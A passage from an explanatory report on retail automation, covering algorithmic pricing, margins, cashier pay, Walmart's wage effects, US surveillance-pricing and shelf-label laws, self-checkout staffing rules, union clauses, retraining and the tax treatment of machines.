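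A lawyer for Norgesgruppen also argues that margins fell during those years (Kausland and Litland, 2026, *Prisjegersaken starter i Gulating lagmannsrett i dag*). Even if they did, they might have fallen further without the agreement. The tribunal found upward pressure on prices, but that finding doesn't establish how much extra customers paid.

Caron calls electronic shelf labels "the critical piece of the puzzle" in Norway because they let the chains raise prices instantly. The authority's published summary and Norway's note to the OECD describe an agreement between companies and extensive in-person price scanning, but do not mention the labels. Labels could shorten the time between seeing a rival's price and matching it, but this case is poor evidence that the labels themselves raise prices.

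### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Petrol stations in Germany have to report their prices publicly, so they don't need workers to check competitors' prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. The software learns from past prices and sales, and most stations that buy it let it change prices without human approval.

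The researchers had no list of the stations that used it, so they looked for sudden changes in four kinds of behaviour, such as how often a station changed its price and how fast it reacted to rivals. If at least two of these changed within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, mostly around the middle of 2017.

Stations that buy the software may differ from others in ways that also affect profit. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether each station would adopt it. This removes some of the bias, but a brand that promotes new software may also be making other changes that affect profit.

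Adopting pricing software raised petrol stations' margins by about 15 per cent, according to Clark and Ershov's summary of the research in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40 per cent. An earlier draft by Assad and her co-authors gave smaller estimates, of 9 and 28 per cent, so the exact figures depend on the method.

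The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had raised profit only by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained as well. Where all the stations adopted it, they also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, as the Norwegian chains did. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any company broke the law.

A 40 per cent rise in the margin raises the price by a much smaller percentage. If a station earned 10 cents a litre on petrol that sold for €1.50, the price would rise by 4 cents, or less than 3 per cent. A driver would pay €2 more for 50 litres.

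By contrast, the Dutch petrol stations described earlier cut their prices by 1 to 2 per cent after removing their staff. So customers can gain when technology lowers a shop's costs, but lose when it helps the shop predict what its rivals will do. Coordinating prices is harder for supermarkets than for petrol stations, because supermarkets sell thousands of products and shoppers care about the total price of their basket. But online sellers can already check one another's prices automatically.

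### Have owners gained?

If large retailers had kept most of their savings, their profit margins should have risen. The table gives operating profit as a share of revenue, from the companies' annual reports.

| Company | Financial year 2014 | Financial year 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart (years ending the following January) | 5.6% | 4.3% |
| Target | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| Kroger | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Costco | 2.9% | 3.6% |

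Margins fell at three of the four chains. This fits the view that competition makes retailers pass savings on to customers, though the chains were also paying for online delivery, higher wages and the new technology. Even with lower margins, their owners may have done better than they would have without automation.

Figures for the whole grocery industry look less favourable to that view. *Feeding America in a Time of Crisis* (2024), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, found that food retailers' revenue exceeded their costs by 7 per cent in the first nine months of 2023, up from the previous peak of 5.6 per cent in 2015. Unusually high inflation in 2021 and 2022 may have made it easier for shops to raise prices by more than their costs rose.

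Some chains also earn money from the data that machine learning needs. Caron testified that one large chain gets more than 35 per cent of its net income from its marketing division, which sells customer data to other companies. Advertisers provide this money, so a shop could earn more from each customer without raising prices.

Owners' share of income can rise even if no shop cuts pay. Autor, Dorn and colleagues argue in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* that technology and globalisation have moved sales towards the most productive firms, which spend less of their revenue on workers. Suppose small shops spend 14 per cent of sales on wages and a big chain spends 8 per cent. If the chain's share of all sales grows from 20 to 50 per cent and wages at every shop stay the same, wages fall from 12.8 to 11 per cent of the industry's sales.

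In American census records from 1982 to 2012, the four largest firms' share of sales in the average retail industry rose from about 15 to about 30 per cent. The labour share fell most in the industries that became most concentrated, and most of the fall came from sales moving between firms. In retail, a rise of 10 percentage points in the top 20 firms' share of sales was associated with a fall of about 0.9 percentage points in the share of sales paid to workers.

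Economists disagree about what this means for customers. A national chain that opens in a town with one supermarket increases concentration nationally but gives local shoppers a choice. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter found in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (2021) that local concentration had fallen. Dominic Smith and Sergio Ocampo used records of what each shop sold and found in *The Evolution of U.S. Retail Concentration* that local retail concentration had risen. Their approach suits the question better because it counts a supermarket and a discount store as competitors when both sell groceries.

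The labour share results also end in 2012, before most of the machine learning in retail, and they are correlations. They measure labour's share as payroll divided by sales, so if wholesale food prices rise and a shop raises its prices to match, this share falls even if neither workers nor owners have gained or lost anything.

### Retail pay and productivity

Between May 2017 and May 2025 the median American cashier's hourly pay rose from $10.11 to $15.81, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is an increase of about 19 per cent after inflation. Retail output per hour rose by about 36 per cent between 2017 and 2025. If cashiers' pay had kept up with output per hour, they would have earned about $18 an hour.

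The missing $2 may not have gone to owners. Retail output is measured by sales, adjusted for price and quality, so when a shop sells a better laptop for the same money, its measured productivity can rise without any change in its staff's work. In a competitive labour market, cashiers' pay would also depend on what they could earn elsewhere, not on how productive shops are. Output per hour across American business grew by roughly 15 per cent in these years, so cashiers did slightly better than that growth would suggest.

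Much of their gain came after 2020. In *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that pay grew fastest among the lowest-paid American workers after the pandemic. This reversed about a third of the growth since 1980 in the pay gap between high earners (the 90th percentile) and low earners (the 10th). Young workers without degrees were especially likely to change employers, and their pay rose quickly.

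The researchers conclude that employers had to compete harder for low-paid workers, which reduced their monopsony power, or ability to hold down wages. Shops had used barcodes and forecasting software for years, but low-paid staff made their largest gains when they could easily find another job.

Low-paid workers have since lost that advantage in pay growth. By mid-2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's wage tracker showed pay rising more slowly for the lowest-paid quarter of workers than for the highest-paid quarter. Even so, cashiers' median pay was 65 per cent of the median for all workers in May 2025, up from 59 per cent in May 2019. These official figures pool several years of surveys, however, so they would be slow to show a reversal.

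### What Walmart did to local pay

Long before machine learning, Walmart grew by being more productive than competing shops. Its effect on nearby workers is therefore a useful test of who gains when a retailer becomes more efficient.

Arindrajit Dube, T. William Lester and Barry Eidlin estimated in *Firm Entry and Wages* (2007) that each new Walmart lowered average retail pay in its county by 0.5 to 0.9 per cent. For someone earning $12 an hour, that is 6 to 11 cents an hour. David Neumark, Junfu Zhang and Stephen Ciccarella found in *The Effects of Wal-Mart on Local Labor Markets* (2008) that a new store reduced a county's retail employment by 2.7 per cent and its retail payroll by 1.5 per cent. Since payroll fell by less than employment, their estimates don't suggest that average pay per worker fell.

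Walmart chooses where to open, perhaps in places that are already growing, so both teams relied on the way the chain spread outwards from Arkansas over time. This works only if distance from Arkansas had no other connection with changes in retail work, an assumption the economist Emek Basker has questioned. Using a different method in *Job Creation or Destruction?* (2005), she found that a new Walmart added about 100 retail jobs to a county at first, but that the gain had shrunk to about 50 after five years.

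Justin Wiltshire compared counties where Walmart opened a Supercenter with counties where local opponents had blocked one. In *Walmart Supercenters and Monopsony Power*, he found that overall employment and earnings fell in the counties with new stores. Later minimum wage increases did not reduce employment there, although they should have if employers had already been paying competitive wages. This is better evidence of monopsony power than low pay alone, but the counties that blocked Walmart may have differed in other ways.

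Walmart's defenders put more weight on prices. In a 2005 study that Walmart paid for, the consultancy Global Insight estimated that the company had lowered American wages by 2.2 per cent and consumer prices by 3.1 per cent, leaving people on average 0.9 per cent better off. The effect varies widely from person to person. A retired shopper gets the lower prices without losing any wages, while a grocery clerk whose pay falls by 5 per cent is worse off even with the lower prices.

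Large retailers can also push local pay up by raising their own wages. Ellora Derenoncourt and colleagues, in *Spillover Effects from Voluntary Employer Minimum Wages* (2021), studied companies such as Amazon, Walmart and Target that raised their lowest wages. When Amazon's advertised pay rose by 10 per cent, other employers in the area raised theirs by an average of 2.6 per cent.

### The claims behind each side's argument

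Employers' best evidence that they aren't keeping the savings is the profit margins of the big chains. A company that keeps about 4 cents of each dollar of sales, and kept more ten years ago, doesn't seem to be keeping large savings. Hamermesh's defence of self-checkout also relies on the claim that competition makes shops pass their savings on. This is plausible in a city with five supermarket chains, but much less so in a small town with one, or where every shop's software immediately matches a rival's price cut.

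Caron, arguing for the unions, says a retailer wouldn't buy expensive shelf labels unless they increased its profit margin. But a company may buy labour-saving equipment just to keep up with rivals, and customers can then end up with the savings. The unions' stronger argument is that shops cut payroll hours when they automate, and the staff who did the work receive little or none of the benefit. That argument depends on whether shops cut the saved hours, as the AFL-CIO's estimate assumes, or move them to other tasks.

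Economists who expect broad gains also rely on the savings being large, since a price cut of 0.36 per cent, as in the earlier supermarket example, does little for anyone. Acemoglu and Restrepo's criticism of so-so technology depends on the savings being small once the retailer has paid for the machine. Retailers and their suppliers have the figures that would show how much each technology saves, but they mostly publish their best results.

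Economists who emphasise monopsony power argue mainly from the claim that shop workers have few good alternatives. The wages of low-paid workers rose strongly after 2020, when their alternatives improved, which supports this view. A cashier's share of the gains from automation may therefore depend less on her own store's software than on whether nearby warehouses or restaurants are hiring.

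## What have unions and governments done about it, and has it worked?

Few shop workers can negotiate alone over how a chain uses new technology, so unions and governments have tried to act for them. Some of their measures ban or pause a technology, or require stores to keep staff beside it. Others give workers a say in how employers introduce it, or help people who lose their jobs. Economists have also proposed changing taxes that make machines cheaper than people. Few of these measures have been properly evaluated, apart from the scheduling laws described earlier. The newest American laws do more for shoppers than for staff.

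### Bans on personal prices and electronic labels

The UFCW wants states to ban both surveillance pricing and electronic shelf labels in grocery shops. Banning surveillance pricing would mainly help shoppers, because it can cost them money but takes little work away from shop staff. Staff would benefit more from the ban on electronic labels, which replace the work of changing price tags even if every customer pays the same price.

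| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it does for shoppers | What it does for jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland's law | In force since 1 October | Stops large food shops and delivery apps from using personal data to charge someone more | Nothing |
| New Jersey's law | Signed in July; takes effect in stages in 2027 | Bans grocery prices based on personal data | Pauses new labels for one year |
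| New York's One Fair Price Act | Passed; awaiting the governor's decision | Bans individual prices based on personal data | Nothing |
| New York's rival bill | Passed by the Senate only | Bans surveillance pricing in larger food shops and in drugstores | Bans labels in the same shops |
| Federal bill | Introduced in the Senate | Bans surveillance pricing in grocery shops | Bans labels in large grocery shops |

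Maryland's legislators considered protecting workers directly, then dropped the idea. As introduced, the *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* (2026) would have barred large food retailers from making any change that weakened rights in an existing union contract unless the union agreed, and workers could have sued for damages. The clause would have helped only unionized staff whose contract covered the work in question. Federal law already stops most employers from changing a union contract on their own while it is in force, so the main gain would have been an easier route to compensation.

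The final law, summarised in the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), protects only shoppers, and has large gaps. A shop can still offer a customer a personal price in exchange for data. The state has to give a shop 45 days to correct a violation before taking action, and customers can't sue. Consumer Reports criticises the law's "industry-friendly loopholes" and weak enforcement. Legislators also removed a rule that would have kept prices the same throughout the business day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Maryland Enacts Food Sector Personalized Pricing Law*. That rule would have given shops slightly less reason to buy electronic labels, although they could still have used the labels to change thousands of prices overnight.

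The New Jersey Legislature's *Fair Price Protection Act* (2026) goes further by pausing the new use of labels while a state agency studies them. Governor Mikie Sherrill said the pause would help to ensure that labels "aren't hurting New Jersey's shoppers or workers" (Brodner, *New Jersey bans grocery stores from using shoppers’ personal data*, 2026). But the act never mentions jobs. It requires the agency to examine the effects of using labels and their impact on surveillance pricing, so the agency may look at paid hours but doesn't have to.

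The timing may also work against the law's purpose. The pause begins on 1 February 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Enacts Fair Price Protection Act Prohibiting Surveillance Pricing for Groceries* (2026), about six months after Sherrill signed the law. Shops can keep, repair or replace the labels they already have, so a chain that wants labels has a good reason to install them before February.

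Based on the AFL-CIO's figures, a one-year pause in installing the labels at 100 shops would preserve roughly 120,000 to 520,000 hours of tag changing, equal to about 75 to 320 jobs for that year. This assumes that the shops would otherwise have cut every hour the labels saved. When the pause ends, they can still install the labels and cut those hours.

NetChoice (2026), a technology industry group, objected that the pause "presumes harm that has not been proven" and that the state could study labels without it. That is true, but a pause could make the study better by keeping some shops on paper tags for a year. Researchers could then compare these shops' staff hours with those of shops that already have labels. The agency must report at least six months before the pause ends, which leaves it little time for this comparison.

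### New York's rival bills

New York came closest to banning labels. The Senate passed a ban in May 2026, which UFCW (2026) celebrated as the first of its kind in the country. In June the Assembly passed only the One Fair Price Act, which doesn't cover labels. Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026) explains that businesses could still change prices by algorithm under that act, as long as they disclosed it and didn't use customers' personal data.

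The failed bill, the New York State Senate's *Protecting Consumers and Jobs from Discriminatory Pricing Act* (2025), would have banned electronic shelf labels in food shops of more than 10,000 square feet, drugstores, and very large general stores that sell groceries. These stores would have had 180 days to return to paper labels. The ban is the part of the bill that would have preserved work. The bill's opening findings predict that surveillance pricing will eliminate "numerous jobs", but they give no evidence and don't explain how charging two customers different prices would put a clerk out of work.

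The union's main argument is also about prices. UFCW's *New York Takes Strong First Step but Falls Short of Protecting Consumers* (2026) calls a label ban "the foolproof way to prevent surveillance pricing". A ban isn't foolproof, because Instacart showed customers different prices in an app, without labels. An ordinary shelf label shows everyone in the aisle the same price, but one that customers have to scan with their own phones could show each of them a personal price. New Jersey's definition of a label covers the scannable kind.

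Prices are probably the better campaign issue. In polling that the union cites, 64 per cent of New York voters thought labels would make groceries more expensive, and there are far more shoppers than clerks. The drawback is that legislators can satisfy shoppers by banning personal pricing without doing anything for clerks, as New York's Assembly did.

Employers object even to the narrower act. In *The No Discounts for New Yorkers Acts* (2026), the Business Council of New York State agrees that companies shouldn't use personal data to charge someone more than the standard price, but says that both bills would also stop them from using the data to offer discounts. Legislators later amended the label bill to allow discounts based on what a customer had bought from the same shop. On 1 December the council was still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the One Fair Price Act, according to Bolt's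 *NYS Surveillance Pricing bill could limit discounts; Business Council urges veto* (2026). She has until the end of the month to decide.

Senators Ben Ray Luján and Jeff Merkley have introduced a bill to ban labels in large grocery shops nationwide. *Luján, Merkley Introduce Legislation to Stop Grocery Price Gouging* (2026), from Luján's office, presents the bill entirely as a way to hold down prices, although UFCW endorsed it. The union next hoped to win a ban in Illinois in the autumn session, according to The Packer's *New Jersey Becomes First in Nation to Ban Grocery ‘Surveillance Pricing’*.

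### Staff beside the machines

Rules on self-checkout staffing protect jobs more directly. California's Senate passed one, SB 1446, in 2024, but the bill died in the Assembly. It would have required grocery shops and drugstores to keep a staffed till open, provide one worker for every two self-checkout machines, and tell staff in advance about technology that affected their jobs.

Long Beach, California, adopted its own rule in 2025. Shops there must have one worker for every three self-checkout machines, and that worker can't have other duties at the same time. Shops must also keep a staffed till open and limit self-checkout customers to 15 items.

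These ratios can remove most of the reason to buy the machines. In the earlier example, four self-checkouts and one attendant replaced two cashiers. Under Long Beach's rule, four machines need two attendants, so the shop saves no labour. Six machines would replace three cashiers and need two attendants, saving one worker. Under California's proposed ratio, the shop in this example would save no labour however many machines it installed.

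Unsurprisingly, then, some Long Beach shops closed their self-checkout lanes. Those that then opened more tills needed more cashier hours, but those that let the queues grow left their cashiers with the same hours and angrier customers, and may have lost sales to shops outside the city. Nobody seems to have compared paid hours in Long Beach with those in neighbouring cities, which would be a fairly simple way to find out whether cashiers gained from the closures.

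The city also wanted to reduce theft and make shops safer. If extra attendants prevent enough theft, the savings could cover part of their wages, and some shops might keep both the machines and the staff.

### Clauses in union contracts

A union contract can set rules for one employer without a new law. American employers with a union usually have to bargain over how new technology will affect staff, but they can often decide alone whether to buy it. A contract can also include a notice period, training, a promise not to dismiss anyone, or severance pay.

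UNITE HERE, which represents hotel, casino and food-service workers, has some of the most detailed technology clauses. Its 2023 contracts with large Las Vegas casinos require employers to give notice of new technology and to train workers for the jobs it creates. Workers who lose their jobs to technology get $2,000 in severance for each year of service. A worker with three years' service would get $6,000, about a seventh of the $42,000 that low-wage workers in Rose and Shem-Tov's study lost on average over six years. The payment also gives the employer a small incentive to find the worker another job.

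Retail contracts dealt with automation before the current interest in AI. The supermarket chain that Andrews studied seems to have kept its no-layoff promise, although it was slow to replace cashiers who left. A clause like this protects the people who vote on the contract, but not future applicants. To protect the number of jobs, a union would have to bargain over minimum staffing or total hours, which costs the employer much more.

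Union agreements at some small shops also contain AI clauses, including the 2026 agreement at the bookseller Solid State Books. But fewer than one in twenty American retail workers belongs to a union, so even excellent clauses would leave most cashiers and stockers unprotected.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026 in a series with the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute, argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs and that unions let them act on that knowledge. According to the paper, union contracts have already limited surveillance and protected workers against displacement. It recommends that Congress pass the PRO Act, which would fine employers who retaliate against union supporters and help new unions get a first contract. The House of Representatives passed the act in 2021, but the Senate did not.

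Business groups say the act would let arbitrators impose contracts that neither side had agreed to. Employers also worry that bargaining delays useful technology, though some European evidence suggests otherwise. Belloc, Burdin and Landini found in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (2023) that workplaces with elected employee representatives were more likely to use robots and data analytics than similar workplaces without them. This may be because well-run companies are more likely to have both. If representatives do make new technology easier to introduce, they may not preserve many jobs.

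No study has compared hours or pay at similar shops with and without an AI clause in their union contracts. Since contracts start and end on different dates, researchers could probably make this comparison once enough chains have agreed to such clauses.

### Benefits and retraining

American unemployment benefits typically replace about half of a worker's earlier pay for up to 26 weeks. For a cashier on $398 a week, that comes to about $5,200 over the full 26 weeks. Many part-timers and recent hires have earned too little to qualify, and benefits don't help people whom a shop never hired.

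Employers prefer to talk about training. Amazon promised $1.2 billion to train 300,000 American employees by 2025, and Walmart counts the staff it has moved into jobs that are in demand. Neither company has published a comparison with similar workers who weren't trained, so these totals don't show how many employees would have found a better job anyway.

Publicly funded job training has a mixed record. In a large randomised evaluation of federal employment programmes, published in 2017, access to training funds brought no clear gain in earnings over 30 months. Some people had barely finished their courses by then, so a longer study might have found a clearer gain.

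Benjamin Hyman measured longer-term effects in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), a study of workers who had lost jobs to foreign competition. Applicants for government help got a lenient or strict investigator more or less by chance, so he could compare similar people who did and did not receive it. Those who received retraining and extended benefits earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but by the end of that period their annual earnings were no higher. Most of the workers in the study had worked in factories, and many had been better paid than cashiers.

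The best results come from programmes that prepare people for particular jobs, such as computer support or health care, with help from local employers. Katz, Roth and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of these programmes in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022) and found that earnings rose by 14 to 39 per cent in the year after training. For a cashier with average earnings, a rise of that size would be worth $2,700 to $7,600 a year.

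Most cashiers probably couldn't get gains like these. The programmes choose applicants who already have basic skills and seem motivated, and the courses can take months. A mother who can work only from ten until two may not be able to attend. There also have to be enough better jobs nearby. Training one cashier as a computer technician doesn't help the colleague who stays and has her hours cut.

### Taxes on labour and machines

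Governments may be encouraging automation by taxing labour more than machines. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that American labour faced an effective tax rate of 25.5 to 33.5 per cent. The rate on equipment and software was about 10 per cent in the 2010s and fell to about 5 per cent after a 2017 reform, mainly because companies could deduct the cost of machines immediately.

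Suppose a worker would do a task for $16 an hour and a machine could do it for $18. Without taxes, the shop would employ the worker. If taxes add 28 per cent to the cost of labour and 5 per cent to the cost of the machine, the worker costs $20.48 and the machine $18.90. The tax system is then the only reason the shop buys this so-so technology, which uses more resources than the worker would.

Acemoglu and his co-authors calculate that better-balanced taxes, mainly lower taxes on labour and higher taxes on capital, would raise employment by about 4 per cent. They see a special tax on automation as a second-best option for when governments can't make that broader change.

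However, the most direct evidence suggests that tax breaks for machines can increase employment. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, by Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, used census records to study American factories that benefited from faster tax deductions for equipment. The factories bought more machines and hired more workers, although wages did not rise. Cheaper equipment lowered their costs enough for them to expand. In the task model's terms, the productivity effect was larger than the displacement effect.

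However, a factory can sell its extra output across the country, while a supermarket that cuts its prices by 0.36 per cent gains few customers. The same tax break could therefore add factory jobs and remove shop jobs. No comparable study of retailers seems to exist.

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) models a tax on robots and finds it worthwhile while workers who trained for routine jobs are still working, because they can't easily switch. After they retire, the best tax in the model is zero, since younger people can choose other careers. This argument is weaker for cashiers, who learn the job in weeks. Their problem is that the other jobs open to them also pay badly.

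An automation tax would also need a definition of automation. A self-checkout would presumably count, but a forecasting system might replace a manager's work in one shop and only an older program in another, and the tax office would have to distinguish the two cases. Balancing overall taxes on labour and capital avoids this problem.

Recent tax policy in the United States and Britain has favored equipment over workers. In 2025, the United States permanently allowed businesses to deduct the full cost of equipment immediately. Britain raised its payroll tax the same year and kept a similar deduction for machinery.

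### Does protecting workers speed up automation?

Employers often warn that higher wages and stricter rules will make them automate sooner. The warning makes sense for measures that raise the cost of a worker. If a machine costs $17 an hour, a shop that pays its cashiers $16 won't buy it, but would buy it if the minimum wage rose to $18. The warning makes much less sense for staffing ratios or a ban on electronic shelf labels, which make the technology more expensive or unavailable.

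Grace Lordan and David Neumark tested the argument in *People Versus Machines* (2018), using American surveys from 1980 to 2015. They classed a job as automatable if it consisted mostly of routine tasks. A $1 rise in the minimum wage reduced the share of low-skilled workers in such jobs by 0.43 percentage points, or about four in every thousand. Low-skilled workers who already held these jobs also became more likely to end up without work. Aaronson and Phelan's finding on routine mental tasks, mentioned earlier, supports this.

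But Lordan and Neumark observed changes in jobs and did not observe whether employers had installed machines. A shop that faces higher wages might instead close a till, shorten its opening hours or expect more from its staff, and the surveys would record the same loss of routine jobs.

In *Minimum Wages, Wages, and Price Pass-Through* (2022), Orley Ashenfelter and Štěpán Jurajda tracked McDonald's restaurants in the United States between 2016 and 2020, when many states raised their minimum wages and the chain was installing touch screens for ordering. They found no link between minimum wage increases and the installation of the screens, and that restaurants raised the price of a Big Mac instead.

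Touch screens, like self-checkouts, have customers do part of a cashier's job, so this is probably the most relevant evidence for shops. But comparing states would miss the effect of wages if head office put screens in every restaurant because wages were rising in general. The same problem applies to Walmart's labels, which it plans to install in all its American stores, including those in states where the legal minimum wage is still $7.25. Local wage laws therefore can't be the main reason for each store's labels, but the company's total wage bill may be.

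Research on total employment is also less worrying than Lordan and Neumark's result. *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (Cengiz, Dube and colleagues, 2019) examined 138 state minimum wage increases and found that the number of low-paid jobs was essentially unchanged five years later. Employers could still have cut routine jobs while adding others, such as picking online orders. A cashier who couldn't do the new job would then lose out.

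Monopsony power could explain why the losses are so small. In the earlier example, a shop preferred an $18-an-hour machine to an eleventh worker at $16.50, because hiring her meant raising the other ten workers' pay from $16 to $16.50. If the law sets a minimum wage of $16.50, the shop has to pay the other ten that much anyway, so the eleventh worker adds only $16.50 an hour to its costs. The shop then hires her instead of buying the machine. At a minimum of $19, it would buy the machine.
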